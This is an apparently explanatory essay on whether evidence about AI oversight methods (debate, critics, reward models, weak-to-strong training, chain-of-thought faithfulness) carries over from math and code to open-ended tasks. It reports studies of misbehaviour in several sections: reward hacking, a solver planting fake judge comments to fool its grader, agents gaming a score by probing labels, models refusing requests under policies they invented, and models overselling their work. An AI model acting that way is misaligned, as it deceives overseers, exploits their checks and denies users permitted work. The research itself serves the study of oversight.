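# The streetlight problem: whether alignment evidence from math and code holds for open-ended tasks

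## The streetlight problem and the difference between checkable and open-ended tasks

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Its streetlight problem is the worry that researchers study tasks where they can measure results, then rely on those results elsewhere. They mostly use math problems, code and multiple-choice questions, because they can mark the answers right or wrong. Many of the tasks people would most like to trust to an AI system, such as giving advice or judging whether another AI system is honest, have no answer key. Experiments can test whether findings from checkable tasks hold for open-ended ones, and there is evidence on both sides.

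The streetlight problem is named after a joke. A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. When the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them here, the man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. This version dates back to at least the 1920s. In an undated Persian version, Nasreddin, a character of Islamic folklore, loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard.

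The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into the methodology of science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), where he named "the principle of the drunkard's search" and complained that it spoiled much of the work in the behavioral sciences. Farris (1968) used the phrase in the title of an MIT working paper, *The drunkard's search in behavioral science*. Noam Chomsky told the same joke to describe science without criticizing it, since science can only look where there is light. The joke fits Kaplan's complaint better, because the drunk knows he lost his keys in the park. But researchers seldom know where the answer is, and what they can study is sometimes a fair sample of the related things they can't.

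### Wentworth's charge and a narrower question

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth applied the streetlight joke to his own field in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He wrote that most people in AI safety work on problems because they are easy, and neglect the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He took this claim as given, linking to other posts for the argument, and focused on how a field could end up that way.

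Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are new to the field. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where nobody can check the report. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. He has some toy results to show, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Over a few hundred careers, the field fills with people like Bob. Wentworth also argues that individual researchers reflexively flinch from any problem that offers no starting point, then rationalize avoiding it.

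Wentworth concedes that under the selection model the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. Funders would reward Bob whether or not debate was worth studying, so the story of Alice and Bob can explain a drift toward tractable work without showing that the drift is a mistake. For that claim, Wentworth relies on arguments he left to other posts.

One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* accused Wentworth of a nirvana fallacy, meaning that he dismissed partial progress for falling short of a full solution. The commenter compared him to older language researchers who insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language, a position that became harder to hold as the networks improved. Another commenter wrote that theoretical work on the "hard" problems lacks feedback loops, so researchers may produce elegant mathematics with no sign of whether it is useful. Wentworth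 replied to the first objection that the test is whether work is general enough to stay relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and several things have changed in ways nobody can yet predict. By that standard, he thought interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, was plausibly on track if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

All of this concerns which problems researchers choose. A narrower question is whether a finding from checkable tasks holds on tasks that nobody can check in the same way. A team might pick a problem that everyone regards as central, such as how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and then run its experiment on exam questions because they come with answers. The choice of problem would be sound, but the evidence would still be narrow. To answer the narrower question, researchers need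 to try the same method on both kinds of task, but they don't need a view on what will decide humanity's survival.

Researchers often say openly that they chose a task because success on it is easy to measure. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had AI agents work on reducing deception, flattery and similar failures in other models, the first reason it gave for choosing this task was that public benchmarks already offered proxies for success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which covers ten such failures, the researchers caution that their results may not generalize to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. There is some reason to take this caution seriously, since Ryan Greenblatt reports in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that current models oversell their work and stop early mostly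 on tasks that are larger, harder or not easily checked by a program.

### Two ways in which tasks differ

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, gave the field its usual terms for checkable and open-ended tasks. In his July 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described "fuzzy" tasks that might not have one "crisp" correct answer. His examples were judging which of two assistant replies is better, whether a statement is true, and whether a long record of an AI agent's actions shows that a human came to harm. He developed the contrast in an essay that November.

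*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute on the risks of handing alignment research to AI agents, defines crisp and fuzzy tasks as two ends of a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. "Checkable" and "open-ended" are plainer names for crisp and fuzzy tasks.

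Their second distinction is based on how well people can judge the output. An open-ended task is easy to supervise if people can tell a good output from a bad one, even when they cannot say how, and hard to supervise if human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

Systematic errors are harder to correct than independent ones. Suppose each of 21 raters is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them is right about 97% of the time, so hiring more raters can fix ordinary unreliability. But if the raters share a bias, the vote only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have voted by a wide margin that it existed.

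Six examples show how the two distinctions cross.

| Task | What settles whether the output is good | Kind | Can people judge it reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof in a formal language | A proof-checking program | Checkable | The program does it for them |
| A program with unit tests | The tests | Checkable | Yes, as far as the tests reach |
| Recognizing a bus in a photo | A glance | Open-ended | Yes |
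| A short story | Readers' judgment | Open-ended | Mostly |
| Advice in a family dispute | Nothing that all sides accept | Open-ended | Often not |
| What an experiment shows about a model's honesty | Argument among experts | Open-ended | Not well |

Bowkis and colleagues class recognizing a bus as an open-ended task because nobody can write down the rule that separates buses from everything else. But people agree so well about buses that the makers of image-recognition benchmarks use their agreement as an answer key. When judgment is this reliable, the distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks has little practical importance.

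Models already write well, and some people take this as a sign that skill on checkable tasks spreads to open-ended ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is open-ended but easy to supervise, because readers can say which draft is better and developers have trained models directly on such judgments. That seems right for ordinary competence, but less obviously so for choosing between two accomplished stories, where readers may disagree about whether something is a flaw or a matter of style.

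Judging a model's honesty belongs at the far end. A researcher can observe that a model told the truth throughout an evaluation, but needs to know what it would do if lying would benefit it and nobody were watching. The researcher cannot safely set up the dangerous version of that situation to find out, so they have to judge how well the evaluation predicts what the model would do there. Repeated trials cannot correct that judgment the way they corrected the physicists.

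Even checkable tasks have open-ended parts. Someone has to decide what the unit tests should cover, and a program can pass every test and still fail its users in a case the test author never considered. A task can also be slow to check without being open-ended. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. The criteria are fairly clear, but testing takes time and money. The post *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* objects to sorting tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify", likening it to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of the post expects AI systems to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other hard-to-verify tasks.

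Tasks also differ in whether a correct answer exists. In the honesty experiment one does, because the model either would lie or would not, though it is hard to find out which. There may be no correct answer in the family dispute, where two siblings disagree about whether to move their mother into a care home against her wishes. Two thoughtful advisers who know everything about the case could still give opposite advice, because one puts more weight on the mother's safety and the other on her right to choose. In his 2024 talk, Leike assumed that the ground truth, meaning the correct label, is "out there somewhere" even if researchers usually cannot get it. That assumption is reasonable for his question about whether a human came to harm, but it may be false for a question about values. If it is false, a method's "accuracy" measures only how often its answers match those of whoever wrote the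 labels.

### The methods whose evidence is in question

**Scalable oversight** methods help a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system's work, usually by having AI systems assist. According to Leike, these methods share the premise that evaluating work is easier than producing it. A person who couldn't have written a long program may still be able to confirm a bug once a second model points to the faulty line. The second model's work is also easier to evaluate than the first's, so a third model could help check the second, and so on. Debate works similarly, in that two models argue and the judge needs to settle only the one point that decides the argument. How far the premise holds depends on the task. Wei notes that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. And when Bowkis and colleagues break a research question into smaller ones, some of the smaller questions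 are still matters of judgment, such as how relevant a given experiment is to the conclusion.

**Reward models and LLM judges** put a number on outputs that no program can mark. To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer they prefer. They then train a model to assign each answer a score $r$, usually so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

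$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scored answer about an 88% chance of being preferred. The reward model learns what people prefer, and it learns about correctness only so far as people prefer correct answers. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then pushes a language model toward answers with high scores. An LLM judge is a language model asked to grade or compare outputs, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's automated audits, where one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a separate judge model grades the transcript. Leike calls this the best measure of alignment available but also very imperfect. Scores from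 reward models and LLM judges contain errors, and a model in training can exploit those errors to raise its score without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** replaces the learned score with an automatic check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the key or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Reward hacking is still possible, for instance when a model writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem, but the model can't exploit errors in a learned model of human preferences, because there isn't one. Wei argues that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking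 takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. He observes that nearly every popular benchmark of the past decade has the first four. The same properties therefore determine both what developers can train on and what researchers can measure. *Benchmarking real work* concludes that benchmarks overstate what models can do, because they undersample the tasks models have practiced least. Alignment experiments that use those benchmarks undersample the same tasks.

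**Written reasoning**, also called the chain of thought, is the text that many models produce before their final answer. It improves results on problems with several steps. It can also help a supervisor catch misbehavior, since a model that plans to cheat on a test may write the plan down. The text is useful for this purpose only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. A model could reach an answer for one reason and write down another. There is less room for this in a long calculation, because the model may need the written steps to reach the result. But a model could give the same advice on the care home without writing out any reasons first. Leike reports that Anthropic's work on scalable oversight made little progress on hard open-ended tasks in 2025. His best guess is that this is because the tasks of this kind that have labels do not benefit from reasoning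 at all.

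## What the standard measurements need from a right answer

To test whether a way of supervising AI systems works, researchers need a better source of truth to compare it with. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on math problems using rewards from a weaker LLM judge, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They chose math because an answer key let them see when the model began to fool the judge, and they kept the key out of training except in one comparison run. They hope the method will help with tasks that have no answer key, such as summarizing long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values.

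If developers had labels for the tasks they care about, they would train on those labels and wouldn't need the judge. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, a post about experiments with a word game, concludes that researchers can't study oversight directly on the tasks that need it, because they wouldn't know whether it had succeeded. So they pick a task they have labels for and withhold the labels during training. They use the labels only to measure how well the method worked, and people who apply the method to real tasks won't have any.

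Four measurements supply much of the evidence, and they depend on the label to different degrees.

### Judge accuracy

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need a set of items, such as proposed solutions to math problems, with a verdict from the judge and a correct label for each. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. It can flatter a judge when most items have the same label. Suppose 90 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts nine in ten whatever their quality, so that it accepts 81 of the correct ones and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. It is right 82% of the time and has detected nothing. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient,

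$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the correct solutions accepted and the wrong ones rejected, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the two kinds of mistake. The undiscriminating judge scores $81 \cdot 1 - 9 \cdot 9 = 0$ on the top line, and a perfect judge scores 1 overall. Kenton and colleagues count a fall in this number during training as reward hacking.

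Without a right answer, both formulas measure only agreement with the labels. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to errors in a model's moral reasoning, defines "correct" verdicts as those that match a benchmark's labels. It acknowledges that these labels reflect a consensus of annotators and may not be the moral truth.

Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, even when every item has a right answer. If a judge and a set of human labels are each right on 80 of 100 yes/no items, they could agree on anywhere from 60 to all 100, depending on how many errors they share. Shared errors count as agreement because a yes/no item has only one wrong answer.

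| Where the errors fall | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same item | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Independently | 64 | 4 | 68% |
| Always on the same items | 80 | 20 | 100% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows. A perfect judge would agree with these labels only 80% of the time, so ranking judges by agreement would place it below one that copied every human mistake. Someone who saw 68% agreement could infer 80% accuracy only by assuming that the errors are independent and that the judge and the labels are equally accurate. On tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, a judge trained on human opinions may well share the flaws, and then the errors would not be independent.

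Researchers can detect shared errors if they have the answer key. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained strong models on labels from weak ones, as an analogy for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The strong models often agreed with the weak ones on more items than the weak ones got right. If a weak model gets 80 items right and the strong model agrees with it on 90, the strong model must have repeated at least 10 of the weak model's mistakes.

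### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues also introduced the usual score for such experiments, performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}.$$

All three inputs to PGR are scores on the same test. The weak baseline is normally the weak supervisor's score. The method's score is that of a strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the score of the same strong model trained on the true labels. Later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keep this procedure. In one of the original experiments, AlexNet, an old image classifier, identified 56.6% of test images correctly. A stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on the true ones. The method therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points,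 a PGR of about 0.42.

A PGR of 0 means that weak supervision did no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it did as well as true labels. Because PGR is a ratio, it can make a small improvement look large. For example, the headline PGR of 45% reported by Kenton and colleagues is a gain of about two percentage points out of a possible gain of fewer than five.

This procedure uses true labels to train the ceiling model and usually the weak supervisor, and to evaluate every model. The method for training the student can also rely on them. Burns and colleagues found that a student's accuracy often peaks partway through training, then falls as it learns its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the peak raised PGR on language benchmarks by 15 percentage points over the end of training, but they call this cheating because finding the peak requires true labels.

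AI agents have found other ways to get right answers without the weak supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set Claude agents to raise PGR, a task they chose because its outcome can be graded automatically. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and inferred its label from whether the score rose. On coding tasks they ran the programs to see which worked, and on math they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. The researchers did their main search on people's preferences between chat replies, which were harder to game, and kept math and code for later checks. When a researcher can check a task's answers, a method may reach them in ways that open-ended tasks do not offer.

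Without right answers, there is no ceiling. Researchers can substitute a model trained on preference labels, but then the ceiling depends on the dataset. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models trained by weak supervisors. On the kind of data they had trained on, the best method's students scored an average of 0.11 points above the substitute ceiling. Even models trained on the original dataset's best labels scored an average of 5.22 points lower on a different preference dataset. Some of that drop may come from unfamiliar prompts, but which reply is preferred may also change between datasets, while a correct answer to a math problem stays correct.

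### The gap between proxy reward and true reward

A reward model or LLM judge supplies a proxy for what developers want. The gap between proxy and true reward measures how far a trained model has exploited the proxy's errors:

$$\text{gap} = R_{\text{proxy}} - R_{\text{true}},$$

where each $R$ is an average over the model's outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe it as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward. The two rewards need a common scale, and a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so they shifted every reward model to give the untrained system an average of 0. As they optimized against the proxy, the true reward at first rose too, and later fell.

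That fall is informative, because simple noise would not produce it. Suppose the proxy is the true reward $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, and $X$ is normally distributed as well. Selecting outputs for a high proxy score then picks up some real quality and some luck, in the proportion

$$\frac{\text{expected true gain}}{\text{proxy gain}} = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

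With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The gap between the proxy and the true reward widens as optimization continues, but the true reward keeps rising. A falling true reward suggests more systematic errors, such as a proxy that learned from ordinary answers that longer is better and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

For a math problem, the true reward can be whether the final answer matches the key, which persuasive writing cannot change. A model could still reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and this reward would miss it. On open-ended tasks, researchers have to choose something to treat as the truth. Gao and colleagues chose a large "gold" reward model, and they acknowledge a second gap, between the labels and what people want, which their experiment cannot measure. This second gap can be large. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable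 LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a strong LLM as the gold standard and found that some trained models scored very well with it. The outputs showed that these models were refusing users' requests on the basis of policies they had made up. The proxy and the gold standard had the same weakness, so the small gap between them was little evidence of quality.

### The hint test for faithfulness

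The hint test measures whether a model's written reasoning mentions something that changed its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answers a question normally, giving $a_{\text{base}}$. It then answers again with a hint toward some option $a_{\text{target}}$, for instance a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The hint counts as having influenced the model only if the new answer differs from $a_{\text{base}}$ and equals $a_{\text{target}}$. A classifier then reads the reasoning in those cases and decides whether it acknowledges the hint:

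$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced responses that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all influenced responses}}.$$

This test depends less on a right answer than the other three. Young chose hints that pointed to wrong options, but argues that errors in the answer key do not affect the rate, since a model that follows a hint without disclosing it is unfaithful whether or not the key is correct. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, hint at any option other than the model's first answer, so they do not use the key to choose the hint.

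The test does need a short list of distinct answers. Suppose a model advises the siblings who disagree about the care home, and the hint is that a professor of geriatrics favors moving their mother. If the advice shifts from "probably keep her at home" to "it depends how often she falls," nobody has a rule for deciding whether the model has switched to the hinted answer. The professor's view might also be a good reason to change the advice, whereas a model that abandons a correct exam answer because of a hint has clearly made a mistake.

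Some versions of the hint test use the answer key. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes arithmetic training in which 75% of the hints are correct. A model can score about 75% by copying the hints, so researchers use problems with wrong hints to tell copying from calculation.

Even on multiple-choice questions, someone must judge without an answer key whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young applied two classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced responses. One put the faithfulness rate at 69.7% and the other at 82.6%. For the professor hints, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. Young did not label responses by hand, so the figures don't show which classifier is more accurate. Zaman and Srivastava also object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. When they sampled one small model's reasoning 16 times per question, the chance that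 at least one sample mentioned the professor was close to 90%. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

### Features that could change the result

Even where a measurement works perfectly on math, the effect it measures may depend on features that open-ended tasks lack. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested some of these features in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They studied methods for getting a model to sort true statements from false ones with no labels, or with labels only for easier questions.

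A math problem has a determinate answer. If a task has none, the right response may be an intermediate score, and methods developed on math may produce overconfident scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value claims and measured how much of the spread in each method's scores came from the math. Math accounted for under 60% of the spread for every method without full labels, and 50% would mean that the scores were equally spread out on the math and the value claims. They concede that the mixture is not very realistic.

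Debate and critique rely on a judge being able to check individual steps, as they can in a math solution. Critiques should help less than they do on math when the steps are matters of judgment.

One error refutes a proof, but advice can contain a mistake and still be the best available. A critic of open-ended work can nearly always find some real flaw, and a judge who treats flaws as decisive will reject good answers. Critique would then look worse on open-ended tasks than on math. A small effect works in the other direction, because a judge who misses one flaw in a long report may still judge the report fairly.

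In standard math datasets, no feature of a solution stands out to the model more than its correctness. When Canavan and colleagues added a line in which a character agreed with one of two solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. They also tested the methods on politicians' statements, which have a political leaning as well as a truth value. When used to identify the true statements, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than truth. Open-ended tasks have many prominent features besides correctness, so results from datasets without them will tend to be too optimistic.

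Researchers usually use datasets with about as many true items as false ones, but someone looking for misbehavior in an AI system's records will have mostly innocent examples. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to separate safe from malicious computer commands. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only a method that took its labels from a separate, easier dataset scored above 0.75. But imbalance does not always hurt, since two of the methods did as well or better on math when every training solution was wrong.

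Finally, a supervisor's errors may be close to random. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. Students trained on randomly wrong labels became much more accurate than the labels. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, it barely improved on the supervisor. Weak models' errors are not purely random, but larger students copied them less than smaller students did. Human errors may be easier to copy, since models learn from human writing. The existing experiments therefore probably make weak supervision look better than it would be with human supervisors.

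Anyone who infers from math to an open-ended task is claiming that none of these differences matters for the effect in question. That may hold for some methods and not others. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* recommends that researchers support the claim by explaining how a method makes up for a supervisor's particular weakness, and why it would do so on the real task. In the post's example, a supervisor is assessing draft legislation. An AI assistant can help if the supervisor skims the text or fails to think through its effects, but it is much less clear how it would help a supervisor who is biased about which effects are good. In the post's word game, a critic that pointed out mistakes fully compensated for supervisors who skipped words, but not for supervisors who gave some words too little weight.

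Defenders of controlled experiments can reply that some failures are visible only in such experiments. In the same game, a model trained by a careful supervisor earned a true score of 3.29, while one trained by a supervisor who skipped words earned 2.78. But the second supervisor believed the score was 4.22. An observer without access to the true scores would have concluded that careless supervision worked better. Canavan and colleagues make a similar point about methods for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A bad method could go undetected until it failed catastrophically.

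This is a good reason to run experiments on math, but the results are better evidence that a method will fail on open-ended tasks than that it will work. Most of the features above make the supervisor's job easier, so if a method fails with their help, there is little reason to trust it without them. If it succeeds, the success may be due to the features rather than the method. Math can also be harder for the supervisor. Kenton and colleagues note that spotting a flawed step was not enough for their judge, which had to decide whether the final answer was correct and might have had to solve the problem itself.

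## Debate and critique as help for a weaker judge

A judge who could not have solved a problem may still follow an argument about it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems for this reason in 2018. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so an equally able opponent could expose a wrong answer. Most tests of debate use questions with right answers, and results vary considerably even on those questions.

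### How the protocols work

Consultancy uses a single adviser. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave an AI consultant one of two possible answers to a question and told it to argue for that answer. The judge questioned the consultant for three rounds and then picked an answer. They ran each question twice, once with a consultant arguing for the right answer and once with a consultant arguing for the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

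Debate adds an opponent by giving two copies of a model opposite answers to defend. In each round, both write an argument at the same time, having read only those from earlier rounds, so neither gets the last word. After the final round the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. In some versions the judge can also question the debaters between rounds.

In proposer-critic debate, one model, the proposer, works out its own answer and argues for it instead of being assigned a side. A second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with that answer and gives reasons. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The natural baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than assigned consultancy, because the proposer never has to defend an answer it would have rejected. It is also closer to ordinary use, where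 people get the answer the AI system itself arrived at.

### Hidden stories and visible problems

Khan and colleagues had judges answer reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified or unverified, so the judge had some solid facts to work with. Debate helped both human and model judges a great deal.

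| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered well over half of the accuracy the model judge lost by not seeing it. Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate when the advisers were debaters but less accurate when they were consultants. The result is encouraging for debate as a training method, since training would reward both debaters for persuading the judge.

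*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports similar comparisons on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the others, which included math, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage was usually that it was a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on the tasks with a hidden article, and its advantage on the rest was small or absent.

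Both results can hold because consultancy is easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a judge gets 80% of math questions right alone but only 50% with a consultant, because it believes whatever the consultant argues. If two debaters' arguments cancel out and the judge goes back to its own opinion, debate beats consultancy by 30 points without helping the judge. Comparing debate with a judge working alone is therefore more informative than the frequent finding that debate beats consultancy.

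The 2024 experiments also let the advisers choose a side. In open consultancy, the judge was as likely to believe a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer as one who had chosen the right one. In debate, where a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also doubted a few more of the right ones. Training a model by rewarding it for convincing such a judge would therefore reinforce its mistakes more under open consultancy than under debate.

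Every task in these two studies had an answer key, so the difference between checkable and open-ended tasks cannot explain the difference in results. The tasks differed in the kind of help the judge needed. A debater can quote the missing facts to a judge who has not read a story, but it is harder to give a judge the skill to follow a proof in a few hundred words. Open-ended tasks can involve either problem. Someone reviewing a long record of an AI agent's actions mostly lacks facts, and a debater can point to the line where the agent deleted the files. But the siblings who disagree about the care home may already know every relevant fact about their mother. The large gains on hidden stories are therefore a better guide to how debate would help the reviewer than to how it would help the siblings.

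### When a critic helps on code and logic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge that can already see everything. They used 976 competitive programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solution must match a hidden grid exactly. They tested five pairs of models, with the stronger model as both proposer and critic and the weaker one as judge.

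Their measure is macro-F1, which like the Matthews coefficient resists flattery by lopsided data. With the same counts as before, the F1 score for correct solutions is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for wrong solutions. The judge from the earlier example, which accepts nine in ten solutions regardless of quality, scores 0.9 on correct solutions and 0.1 on wrong ones. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.5, even though its accuracy is 82%.

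| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

Debate produced gains of 7 to 16 points on three of the five pairings, and the other two results are indistinguishable from no effect. Where debate helped, it improved the judges' performance far more on wrong solutions than on correct ones. A proposer's explanation made two of the three judges too willing to agree, and the critic gave them a specific objection to weigh against that explanation, such as an input on which the program would fail.

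Elasky and colleagues found that in the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. Models were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage was not enough. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the cases the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarized what the two sides had claimed. Because the two conditions always occurred together, the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The researchers also warn that five pairings are few and that the conditions may partly reflect the models' general capability.

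In the successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic. Debate raised the judge only to the critic's level, so the judge is likely to repeat any systematic errors the critic makes. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and a single independent critique did as well as several rounds of argument.

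Elasky and colleagues recommend that anyone planning to use debate first check whether the critic beats the judge on the tasks in question. This is easy on code, but open-ended tasks have no labels to show which of them judges better. The second condition, that the judge tests the critic's claims, is easier to check because a researcher can read the judge's reasoning. However, while a judge can trace a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, it may have nothing comparable to try when a critic objects that an experiment has a hidden confound. Elasky and colleagues describe transfer to such "fuzzier" domains as a hypothesis that their experiments do not test.

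### Training a model against a critic

Models in these experiments argued but did not learn from the outcome. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues used a critic during training, in the math experiment described in the previous section. The same model writes a solution as the solver and attacks it in a short reply as the critic. The weaker judge then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes accept the solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The comparison run trains the solver on the judge's votes with no critic.

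Without a critic, the judge's Matthews coefficient fell steadily. The solver learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's or a critic's words, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

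At their best, models trained with debate answered 74.7% of new problems correctly. The figure was 72.6% for the run without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. Taking the run without a critic as the baseline and the answer-key model as the ceiling gives the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45.$$

The 45% figure compares the two methods at their peaks. Someone training on an open-ended task would have no answer key to locate the peak and would have to stop at an arbitrary point, quite possibly after the run without a critic had begun to decline. If the same decline happens on open-ended tasks, the figure understates debate's practical advantage. Kenton and colleagues also consider debate's steadiness more important than its higher peak.

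The result depended on limiting the length of the critic's replies. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored lengthy criticism. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues believe that without such restrictions, debate training will by default teach the critic to exploit the judge. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier math problems, in which debate training made the solver more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

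Even the successful critic did not become honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out skipped steps and quibbled over the wording of problems. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes in math because they had no bearing on the final answer. A similar objection to the wording of a policy proposal or a piece of advice might be reasonable, and the judge would have no final answer to weigh it against.

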